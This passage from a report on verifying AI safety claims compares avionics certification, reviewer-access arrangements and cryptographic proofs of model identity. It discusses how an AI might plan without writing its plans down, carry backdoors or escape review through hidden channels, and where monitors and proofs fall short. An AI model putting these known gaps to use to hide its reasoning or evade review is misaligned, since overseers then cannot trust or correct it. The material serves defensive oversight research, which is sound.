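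The FAA can also delegate reviews to approved engineers who may work for the developer, as it did with Boeing employees on the 737 MAX. It may also choose not to take part in the usual exchanges about the software. The developer can then meet that stage's objectives by producing the required records. A relying party who knows only that software complies with DO-178C therefore doesn't know how much of the design anyone at the authority has read.

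*Understanding DO-178C Certification Artifacts and Software Life Cycle Data Items*, from the engineering company eInfochips, lists only three documents that the developer must submit: the certification plan, the configuration index and the accomplishment summary. Unless the authority asks for more, the source code, detailed design and test records can stay with the developer, even though the code and design are part of the official definition of the approved product for Levels A to C.

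Inspectors also check that the software under test is the approved version. According to the FAA, before an official flight test an inspector either watches someone load the software onto the aircraft or examines the loading records. A checksum, a short number calculated from the file, can confirm that the software loaded correctly. In the running example of the fictional AI developer, a similar inspection would provide evidence for premise P3, that the model tested is the model in use.

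The public sees much less. Anyone can read the FAA's guidance and the data sheet for an approved aircraft, which lists facts such as its engines and weight limits, but the review team sends its report to the developer. A passenger can't check the requirement for the thrust reverser and has to rely on the authority's judgement.

### Process evidence and product evidence

Critics of DO-178C object that it measures how people made the software rather than how safe it is. The FAA itself called the previous version "process-oriented guidance". A careful team could meet all 71 objectives and still build a dangerous product from a bad requirement. No one has shown that meeting the objectives brings the failure rate below one per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini's argument applies here too, because nobody can observe enough flights to establish such a link.

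Defenders can reply that many of the records describe the product directly. The reviewers see the code, and the developer runs the tests on the program that will fly. Reviewers can also use the records to rule out particular errors. In the reverser example, the missing link and the coverage report identify a specific line of code that could open the reverser in flight, which is stronger evidence than a certificate that the programmers followed good practice.

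Defenders also point to the safety record of airliners, which is very good but not perfect. In 2008 an Airbus A330 flying over the Indian Ocean suddenly pitched down, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators found that a limitation in its flight-control software had allowed false data from one unit to trigger the dive. They knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Even 28 million hours with no failures would show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 9 million hours, a limit roughly a hundred times weaker than one per billion hours.

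The service record also doesn't show how much the standard contributed to safety. Airliners have backup computers and pilots who can take over, and many still fly with software approved under earlier versions of DO-178. The record is good reason to keep using the method, but the case for design evidence depends more on the specific errors it can expose.

### Where a neural network breaks the method

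Suppose the aircraft's maker replaces the height condition with a neural network that uses camera images to determine whether the aircraft is over a runway. One system requirement might be that the network must detect runways in fog. No single line of code implements that requirement, because the program multiplies the image by millions of learned weights, and the same lines run whether the answer is right or wrong.

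Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why the two main checks fail for neural networks. People can't interpret the individual weights, so they can't trace requirements to the implementation. Every input uses all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, which makes coverage uninformative. If the network had learned to detect a runway whenever a certain pattern appeared in the image, no unexplained line of code or gap in coverage would reveal it. The mechanics' shortcut could be hidden in the weights without appearing in the records that exposed it in ordinary software.

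EASA's main response is *learning assurance*, which extends the checks to the data and training that produced the network. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), written with a company that develops AI for aircraft, describes a W-shaped process. Engineers manage the data, train the network and verify what it has learned, and then implement it on the aircraft's computer and verify it again. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the guidance, reviewers would inspect:

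- the requirements for the data, and evidence that the examples are complete, correctly labelled and typical of the conditions in which the system will operate;
- the training procedure and a history that links each version of the model to its data and training run;
- results on separate data, tests with small changes to the input, and an estimate of how far performance on new inputs could fall short;
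- evidence that converting the trained network to run on the aircraft's computer did not change its behaviour.

These records would let a reviewer trace the network back to its training data, but not trace an individual decision back to a requirement. For example, a training history can show that the developer used too few images of fog, but not which weights handle fog or whether they also do something else. Even the links between the records need work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes defining the operating conditions and tracing from them to the network as a key remaining challenge under EASA's framework.

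Regulators have therefore started with uses where failure would do less harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first exclude machine learning from Level A and B components, and that the FAA has agreed on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, chose this Level D function because the pilot can ignore the advice. To start the process, the company gave the FAA a description of the network's design, its training data and procedure, and its test results. The network had to meet the same safety standard as conventional software.

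*ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a joint standard, has similar limits. Its first edition would cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and nothing above Level C. Reinforcement learning would be covered only in a second edition, so the first would not apply to today's leading chatbots. An early draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but that month EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development.

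Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the FAA is concerned that the draft of this new standard emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA wants developers to set requirements for measurable properties, such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input and how fully the data covers the valid inputs, and then to show that the finished system meets them. A reviewer would learn more about the product from such measurements than from a training history alone. But the measurements depend on defining the inputs the system should handle, which is far easier for a system that advises on cruising altitude than for a chatbot that people can ask anything.

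EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published further draft guidance for comment, covering reinforcement learning and systems that can operate with no human present (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) suggested that authorities ask what documents, test evidence and audit access they need, and which material they can review themselves.

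### The design facts that would settle P1

The fictional AI developer's premise P1 is that the reasoning that matters appears in the text. The main threat to this premise was a hidden feedback connection in the network. The weights might determine how the model uses such a connection, but the connection has to be in the program that runs the network. That program is ordinary software, so the methods that fail on weights still work on it.

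An aviation-style reviewer would turn the point into a requirement: *no result from a higher layer may reach a lower layer except through a written token*. The reviewer would then find every place where the program passes data into a layer and check where the data comes from. An architecture diagram would show where to look, but the reviewer would also need the source code because the program may differ from the diagram. A checksum could link the reviewed program to the one on the developer's servers.

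The reviewer should also inspect the surrounding software. A separate model might do some of the planning, or the system might store notes that never appear in the transcript. The developer might also show readers a summary of the reasoning instead of the original text. Any of these could undermine P1 even if the network itself had no hidden connection.

If the reviewer found any hidden route, the developer would need better evidence for P1 than its transcripts. If there was none, the reviewer could rule out long chains of unwritten reasoning.

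The training records could also show whether the developer ever rewarded the model for how its reasoning looked, either deliberately or through an error like the one Anthropic reported. But even records that showed no such reward would not prove that the model's written reasoning is honest. To settle that part of P1, the reviewer would also need tests of the model's behaviour, such as checking whether changing its written reasoning changes what it does.

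## How reviewers are given access to confidential designs

A reviewer looking for a hidden feedback connection in the fictional AI developer's system would have to read source code that the developer treats as a trade secret. Companies in other industries let outsiders read such material under several arrangements, which they often combine. The arrangements differ in who controls the reading site, what the reviewer may take away, and what the reviewer still can't check.

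### From confidentiality agreements to court orders

The simplest arrangement is a *non-disclosure agreement*, a contract in which the reviewer promises to keep the developer's information secret. The developer sends documents, and the reviewer reads them in an office the developer does not control. The reviewer could copy the files, so the developer relies on the threat of a lawsuit and usually limits what the reviewer may publish. The reviewer can work unobserved but sees only the files the developer chose to send. If the developer sent an outdated diagram of the network, the reviewer might never find out.

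A developer with more to lose may insist on *supervised reading on site*, where the reviewer reads the code on the developer's computer while an employee watches. The reviewer can take away only notes, and the employee may check them first. This makes copying hard, but a reviewer with a few days and no analysis tools can't check a large program, or later show anyone the passage behind a conclusion.

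A reviewer given a *company-issued device* works on a laptop that the developer owns and monitors, and can use it off-site for weeks. The files stay on the developer's systems, and the developer can cut off access at any time. If a search for documents about a feedback connection finds nothing, the reviewer can't tell whether none exist or the account lacks permission to see them. The developer may also see what the reviewer searches for. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent developers from seeing this, because a developer that knows the tests can prepare its next model for them. In an *embedded assessment*, such as those at Anthropic and OpenAI, outsiders temporarily work inside the developer with nearly the same access as staff.

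Companies planning a merger often use *separated review teams*, also called clean teams. Competition law may forbid the companies from sharing prices with each other, so a small group reads both price lists and tells the managers only how much the merger would save. In an AI review, an inner team could read the design in a room the developer controls, and a lawyer could check each finding before it went to an outer team that writes the public report. The outer team could not check the inner team's work, so it would itself be a relying party.

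In *source code escrow*, the developer deposits its code with a neutral company, which releases it to a customer only after a stated event, such as the developer's bankruptcy. The escrow company can build the program from the deposited files to check that they are complete, but this doesn't show that the program is safe. AI developers could use escrow to preserve evidence by depositing the code and weights of every release, so that investigators could examine the version involved in an accident.

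A *protective order* is a court's instruction on how the parties to a lawsuit must handle secrets. The other arrangements usually depend on the developer's consent, but a court can compel disclosure. In American patent cases, the developer typically puts its code on an offline computer in a locked room, where the other side's experts may read it and print short extracts. In 2024 OpenAI accepted similar terms when authors suing it for copyright infringement asked to inspect its training data.

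Court-ordered review can expose safety problems too. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after Michael Barr, a software expert, described faults he had found by reading the confidential source code for the car's throttle. But experts in a lawsuit can investigate only questions relevant to the case, usually after someone has been hurt, and much of what they find may stay sealed.

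### Common Criteria

Under the *Common Criteria*, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems, how much of the design a reviewer sees depends on the level of confidence the developer wants to claim. The developer writes a *security target*, which states what the product protects and against which threats. A licensed laboratory checks the product against this document under confidentiality rules, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The standard defines seven levels of confidence, called Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs), and the laboratory sees more of the design at each higher level.

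| Level | What the developer must disclose about the security functions |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | How users and other programs interact with them |
| EAL2 | Also their main subsystems, and how they resist tampering |
| EAL3 | More detail about the subsystems and interfaces |
| EAL4 | Also the design of individual modules, and the source code, which the laboratory samples |
| EAL5 | Also a design in a more precise notation, and evidence that the code is well structured |
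| EAL6 | Also a mathematical model of the security rules, and a map linking all the code to the design |
| EAL7 | Also a mathematical specification and high-level design, with proof that they agree |

A laboratory reviewing the fictional developer at EAL2 or EAL3 would have to rely on the developer's description of its network. The laboratory could compare that description with the code only from EAL4 up, and even then it might miss the hidden connection if its sample left out the relevant file.

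A higher level means closer scrutiny of the claims in the security target, but the developer chooses most of those claims. If the fictional developer's target did not mention written reasoning, evaluators could ignore the connection even at EAL7. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, and Microsoft kept issuing security fixes for it for years. The public can read a version of the security target and a report on the certification, but not the design evidence. Unless governments have agreed on shared requirements for a type of product, they generally recognise each other's certificates only up to EAL2, which does not require laboratories to read source code.

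### The Huawei centre in Britain

Britain arranged much deeper access to the products of Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. The government was concerned about Huawei's role in critical networks, and under an agreement with it, the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had the final say over which products the evaluation centre's staff examined.

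From 2014, an oversight board supervised the centre and reported every year to the prime minister's National Security Adviser. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telephone companies. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), the centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019. All permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they received it. The board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) and *Annual Report 2019* (2019) mention four recruits who failed the vetting and had to leave.

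In 2018 the centre moved to a new building, which government security teams judged secure enough for its work and Huawei's headquarters approved to hold all of the company's source code. In 2019 the staff examined 42 products individually, along with four sets of Huawei equipment as telephone companies had installed or planned to install them. They reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected telephone companies and Huawei at the same time, but if a flaw threatened the whole country, they could delay giving Huawei the details, as they did once in 2019.

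Reading source code is useful only if the equipment in the network runs software built from that code. Engineers convert source code into a *binary*, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. If the centre could build a binary in Banbury that matched the one in a British network, it would know it had reviewed the right code. The board called this match *binary equivalence*.

The centre first tried to show binary equivalence in 2011 and failed. Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the code for the features that British telephone companies had bought. Huawei did not commit to providing all of the code until December 2016. During 2017 it redelivered the code for every product, and the centre found that every new package contained more code than before. The centre's vetted staff had therefore worked from incomplete source code for about its first six years.

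The centre had all the code, but Huawei's own engineers could not reliably build the same binary twice. Huawei examined four products from different parts of its range and found the same weakness in all of them. By the 2018 report, the engineers had made one product's build repeatable, but no British telephone company had installed that version yet. The centre had matched eight product builds by the 2020 report. The NCSC still doubted that this would last, because Huawei had achieved the matches through a special project for Britain rather than its normal build process. The centre also had to review five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, because Britain's four mobile operators used different ones.

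The code revealed problems that tests of the finished equipment might have missed. Huawei's rules banned certain programming functions as unsafe, but its developers used them widely and sometimes redefined safe functions as unsafe ones. The NCSC suspected some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment that connects homes and offices to the network. Huawei fixed them, but the fix added a command that could switch off other protections. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects.

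GSMA's *Huawei RAN NESAS Audit Report Summary Report* (2020), published under a scheme run by the mobile industry's trade body, gave a much more favourable picture of Huawei's development process. It marked the process for 4G and 5G base stations as compliant on source code review, version control and automated building. Yet when the centre read the code of Huawei's 4G base station in 2019, it found poor coding and evidence that developers were breaking the company's own rules. The two results are compatible, since a company can document a good process and fail to follow it. A relying party who saw only the audit would have had no warning of the problems the centre found.

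The board advised in its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) that risks to national security from Huawei's equipment "have been sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 it could give only "limited assurance" of this, and it repeated that verdict in 2019 and 2020. Its confidence had fallen as the centre learned more. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), published by the law firm, called the board's 2019 report the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei's security that any government had made. The NCSC said that even limited assurance was possible only because the centre's work had given people in Britain a fairly good understanding of the defects.

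The review continued to depend on Huawei's cooperation and on events outside Britain. American sanctions made it harder for the centre to buy equipment, so in November 2020 it moved into a separate company, which Huawei still owned indirectly. The board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) says that Huawei was late in delivering six of nine hardware requests that year, though this did not affect the centre's work, and that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's choice of products to review. Auditors from Ernst & Young found each year that the centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters, but the board had not asked them to judge whether the arrangement was suitable. In July 2020 the NCSC advised telephone companies to stop buying some Huawei products because it feared that new American rules would leave it and the centre unable to provide enough assurance about those products.

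### Four assurance levels for AI

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). As with Common Criteria, higher levels require deeper access. They also require longer reviews and rely less on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Access | Duration | Estimated cost | Errors it can detect | Errors it cannot detect |
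|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access to several versions, with written reasoning and filters on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
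| AAL-2 | Grey-box access; samples of training logs and data; full safety cases; staff interviews | Months at least | $1 million or more | Carelessness; selective reporting of good test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware supplies |
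| AAL-4 | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, a reviewer would largely have to take the fictional developer's word that the network contains no hidden connection. At AAL-2, the reviewer could read the full safety case and compare statistical signatures of the tested model and the model in use, which would help with premise P3. The reviewer could count on access to any code relevant to P1 only at AAL-3.

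Even a reviewer with deep access can reach a misleading conclusion by examining the wrong part of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn of *abstraction errors*, in which a correct finding about one part gives a false impression of the whole. For example, a reviewer might correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled while the company's staff use a more dangerous model internally. Or the reviewer might approve the customer login system when thieves could copy the model's weights from the training computers.

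The last two columns of the table are predictions, and nobody has tested them for the upper levels. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of AI practice when they wrote, and thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if investment began soon. The Huawei centre is a useful comparison because it had vetted staff and many years of access to source code, yet for years the code it received was incomplete. A reviewer given nominal white-box access to an AI system would likewise need a way to check that the files were complete.

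For the highest levels, Brundage and colleagues suggest accounting for all the developer's computing power, sampling its records at random and protecting employees who report omissions. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, they want the reviewer to count the refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do.

### What each kind of access puts at risk

Hurel and colleagues developed an *access–risk matrix* to help developers see what could go wrong if they grant such access. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The matrix rates a risk as high if the access is a main route to the harm, medium if it clearly helps and low if it contributes only indirectly. The table gives part of the matrix, with a dash where the matrix lists no risk.

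| What the reviewer can reach | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its abilities | Tampering | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | Low | Medium |
| Weights and architecture, read only | High | Medium | – | High | – |
| Weights, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High | – |
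| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Even black-box access carries some risk, because a rival can use a model's answers to train a copy. Access that allows changes to the model is the riskiest, since an intruder could plant a backdoor or remove safeguards. Each risk has its own remedies. For example, to prevent access from outlasting a review, Hurel and colleagues recommend passwords that expire automatically and a checklist for closing accounts.

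The matrix's ratings are meant as indicative, and some are open to question. The matrix lists no risk of lingering access for someone who can read the weights, yet a forgotten account could let a thief copy them months later. It also puts weights and architecture in the same row, so a developer that refused the whole row to protect the weights would also withhold the architecture, which is less dangerous to share and is needed to look for the hidden connection.

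### Fitting access to purpose

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues that access should depend on the purpose of the review. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says reviewers should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and developers should protect secrets such as training data and weights. A reviewer repeating a developer's tests would need a nearly identical model, the exact questions and the scoring rules. A reviewer checking the argument in a safety case would need documents about the risks, the tests and the criteria for release. A reviewer looking for new dangers might need a model with limited safety training.

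This is sensible for many reviews. A biologist doesn't need to see the model's weights to judge whether a test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbes. The Forum also acknowledges that narrower reviews can miss problems. Someone who checks only the design of a test can't see mistakes made while running it, and a safety case describes how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

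But whoever defines the purpose of a review also decides what access it requires. According to the Forum, developers choose when to bring in reviewers and how deeply to involve them. The fictional developer could hire a reviewer to judge whether readers notice harmful plans in its transcripts. The reviewer would then need only the transcripts, and nobody would examine whether the network can plan without writing its plans down.

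A limit on access can look reasonable and still undermine a review. Huawei gave the centre only the code for features that British companies had bought, and without the rest the centre could not match the code to the product. Brundage and colleagues want reviewers to be able to adjust the scope as problems emerge, and independent mediators to settle disputes over access quickly. These protections would make a rule of minimum access much less likely to hide a problem.

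### Leaks and compartments

Developers object that every person with deep access is another possible source of leaks. Hurel and colleagues cite LLaMA, a language model that Meta gave to approved researchers in 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. They also cite a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with stealing secrets about its AI supercomputers. These cases show that the danger is real, but they don't show how often reviewers leak, and Hurel and colleagues don't present them as leaks from safety reviews.

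The added risk depends partly on how many people already have access. If 500 employees can read the fictional developer's source code, admitting five reviewers increases the number of readers by 1%. This adds little risk unless the reviewers are far more careless than the staff or far more attractive to spies. But if only ten employees can copy the weights, giving five reviewers the same access increases the number of people who can copy them by 50%.

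The weights also need more protection than most other evidence, such as a safety case, because a thief could run the model without its filters. This is a strong argument against letting weights leave the developer's systems, but a much weaker one against letting a reviewer run tests on those systems. Meta gave researchers their own copies of LLaMA. Keeping the weights on its own computers would have prevented leaks through those copies.

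Supporters of deeper access reply that developers can divide it among several reviewers, so that someone who stole one reviewer's laptop would get only part of the design. One reviewer could read the network's code on site, another could examine the training records on a company laptop, and a third could test the model on the developer's computers, perhaps inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor. Brundage and colleagues point to similar divisions in other industries.

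Compartments can also hide problems that span several parts. One reviewer might check the code and find no hidden connection in the network, while another checks the training records and finds nothing wrong. Neither would notice that a separate program passes private notes to the model between tasks. At least one trusted person therefore needs to see how the parts fit together and have the authority to request more information. That person would be a valuable target for spies, but one person working on site is much easier to protect than a team with copies of everything.

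A reviewer may be able to check P1 while taking away very little information. One engineer could read the relevant code at the developer's office and report only whether any route bypasses the written text. Rivals would learn one fact about the architecture, and the weights would stay at the office. The developer could still object that this fact is valuable, but it could no longer argue that checking P1 requires handing over the model.

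## What can be proved without revealing the design

If a developer refuses to let any engineer read its code, the reviewer needs evidence that does not depend on seeing the design. Cryptographers have worked on such problems since the 1980s, and arms inspectors face similar ones. Their methods can prove some facts about a hidden system almost beyond doubt, but a safety claim usually depends on other facts as well.

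### Commitments

A *cryptographic commitment* lets a developer fix a secret now and reveal it later, with no chance to change it in between. The usual tool is a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Different files can share a fingerprint, but with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two that do.

Suppose an AI developer agrees to record whether its network has a hidden feedback connection, but will reveal the answer only if a court demands it. If the developer published the hash, or fingerprint, of the word "no", anyone could compute the fingerprints of "yes" and "no" and see which one matched. So the developer writes "no" followed by 40 random digits and publishes the fingerprint of the whole line. If a court later demands the answer, the developer reveals the line, and anyone can check it by recomputing the fingerprint. The random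 digits hide the answer until then, and the hash function prevents the developer from switching to "yes".

The developer could still have committed to false information. Like escrow, a commitment is most useful for preserving evidence, because a developer that has published a fingerprint of each release can't later give investigators a cleaned-up version. The highest assurance level proposed by Brundage and colleagues relies on tamper-evident records of this general kind.

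### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a reviewer that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the standard teaching example, a developer claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, but wants to keep the colouring secret. The map has 20 borders.

1. The developer shuffles the colours, for example by turning every red country blue and every blue one red, and makes a separate commitment to each country's colour.
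2. The reviewer picks one border at random.
3. The developer opens the two commitments on either side of it, and the reviewer checks that the colours differ.

The developer and reviewer repeat this check many times, shuffling the colours afresh each time. If the colouring breaks the rule anywhere, each round has at least a 1 in 20 chance of exposing it, so a cheating developer has at most about a 1 in 28,500 chance of passing 200 rounds. The reviewer sees only two different colours in each round, and because of the shuffle they could be any pair. The reviewer could have written an equally convincing list of random pairs without the developer's help.

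Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in the 1980s that this game can prove much more than colourings. If a computer can quickly check the evidence for a statement, a mathematician can turn the statement into a colouring problem. One such statement is "the weights I committed to, applied to this question, give this answer". Modern systems use more efficient mathematics and replace the reviewer's random choices with a hash function, so the developer can produce a single file that anyone can check later.

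### Confirming a warhead without learning its design

Nuclear treaties have mostly limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count. If a treaty limited warheads, inspectors would need to confirm that an object was a real warhead. The owner would refuse to show them the inside, partly because the design could help others build one.

In the 1990s, engineers began to build *information barriers*, sealed instruments that measure an object and show only a green or a red light. But whether the inspector or the object's owner builds the instrument, the other has to trust it. The inspector may suspect that the owner has rigged the lights, and the owner may suspect that the instrument secretly stores its measurements.

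In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret. In a simple version with marbles, an owner has two closed cups and claims that they hold the same number of marbles, but wants to hide that the number is 30. The owner prepares two buckets with 70 marbles each. The inspector chooses at random which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each and learns nothing about the 30. If the second cup held only 25, the owner could put 75 marbles in one bucket so that both totals came to 100. But half the time the inspector would pair the cups and buckets the other way and count 105 and 95. A cheating owner would go undetected through ten rounds about once in a thousand attempts.

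In the real method, a beam of neutrons passes through the object to a bank of detectors. The owner preloads each detector with a count that a genuine warhead should bring to a fixed total. A genuine warhead therefore produces a blank image, apart from random variation, while a fake leaves a pattern. The inspector chooses which set of detectors to use with the object and which to use with a reference warhead. Researchers demonstrated the idea in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes.

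Verifying a nuclear warhead closely resembles reviewing a secret AI model. In both cases the owner has good reasons to hide the design, the reviewer has good reasons to fear a substitute, and either could tamper with the instruments. But the neutron test shows only that the inspected object matches a reference warhead. Inspectors could choose that reference at random from deployed missiles, on the reasonable assumption that a country would not rely on fakes for its defence. AI reviewers have no comparable reference, because nobody has a language model that everyone knows to be safe.

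### Secure enclaves and the trials so far

A *secure enclave*, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read, is the closest thing in computing to an information barrier. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how outsiders can check one. The hardware signs a certificate stating which program is running, and an auditor compares it with the fingerprint of the published source code.

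Suppose a reviewer has 500 secret questions about nerve gas and the developer has secret weights. They agree on a short program that puts the questions to the model, grades the answers and prints the number of failures. Each side encrypts its secret so that only an enclave running exactly that program can decrypt it. If the program prints 12, both sides learn that the model failed 12 questions, but neither sees the other's secret.

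The two sides no longer have to trust each other, but both must trust the company that made the chip. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists the maker's master keys, its built-in software, and side channels, such as timing, that can leak secrets as things that could go wrong. Nvidia's paper on its H100 enclave excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Miller also reports that a routing service dropped three AI providers after an investigator planted fake secrets in prompts to catch anyone who misused them. The three apparently included one that runs models only in enclaves. This is a reason not to treat enclaves as a guarantee, though the sample is too small to show that they make leaks more likely.

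In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, ran an early trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes it as a small-scale test on an H100, with an open-source model standing in for Anthropic's own. OpenMined's later *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and says the questions came from a public biology dataset. Because the model and the questions were both public, neither side had a real secret at risk.

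In later trials that OpenMined describes, AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions. The testers couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers. The model was one of Google's smaller ones. The tests ran in secure enclaves in Google's own cloud, so the developer's parent company had physical control of the machines.

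In the trials, the developer could not see the test questions, which makes it harder to prepare a model for the test. The evaluators learned nothing from the trials about the network's structure. In principle, an enclave could run a program that searches secret source code for a feedback connection and prints only "yes" or "no", if both sides trusted the search.

### Proving which model answered

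Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a chip maker, but they used to take far too long for large models. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of talks on checking AI systems, says they have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model. In November 2026, Anthropic, working with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, released a much faster prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider first commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it.

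Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens on one H100. The developer must also commit to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

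A rival system called Sable covers the whole reply but does not hide the weights (Solberg, *Sable*, 2026). Repeated proofs would leak them, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Text covered by one proof | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens in the main test |
| Computing time compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
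| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What the proof checks | One token, unless the user chooses a looser check of every token | Every token, the random choices between tokens, and where the reply stops |

Each team measured its computing time against a different way of running its model, so the times are not directly comparable. Solberg, who built Sable, points out that FlashProve would accept a reply that the provider had cut short.

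Both systems prove the output of a slightly altered model. Language models normally use arithmetic that rounds after each step, and the result can change with the order of the steps. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so both teams converted their models to whole numbers. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version gave a different most likely next token from the ordinary 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable the figure was 13.7%. A developer would have to serve the whole-number version to customers, or accept that some replies it produced honestly would fail the check.

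Song proposes leaving the model unchanged and checking random samples of its calculations, allowing for rounding. But at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

Proving every reply at FlashProve's cost would be impractical for a large service, but a reviewer could ask for proofs of a random sample. Proving 1 reply in 1,000 would add roughly 7% to 9% to the developer's computing bill. If the developer secretly used another model for 1% of its replies, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The developer would have to commit to all its replies before learning which ones the reviewer picked. Even then, it could probably use another model for a single customer without being caught.

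### What an identity proof leaves open

For the fictional developer, such a proof would establish P3, that the model tested is the model in use. A reviewer who wants 46,000 failure-free answers, enough to support a claim of less than 1 failure in 10,000, could ask for a proof with each answer. If each answer were a single token, such as "yes" or "no", one H100 could produce the proofs in about five days. The test results would then apply to every later reply that comes with a proof from the same commitment.

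The proof would have no bearing on P1 or P2, which concern whether the written reasoning reveals the model's plans and whether readers would notice harm in it. If a model plotted in secret and wrote innocent text, its replies would still come with valid proofs, as would those of a model with a hidden backdoor. Song explicitly excludes the case of a model that strategically shortens its written reasoning.

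A proof could still help with P1 indirectly. If the proof hides only the weights, the reviewer must know the formula that uses them, and that formula shows how the layers connect. The reviewer could see whether the formula contains the hidden feedback connection, and checking every token would show that the formula produced the reply. The developer would have to disclose its architecture. Song wants to hide the number of layers and other structural details too, and the more a system hides, the less a reviewer can learn this way.

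### Proofs about the program

A developer can also try to prove that its program obeys a rule. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee introduced *proof-carrying code*, in which the developer supplies a program with a proof that it is safe to run. The recipient can check the proof automatically, without having to trust the developer.

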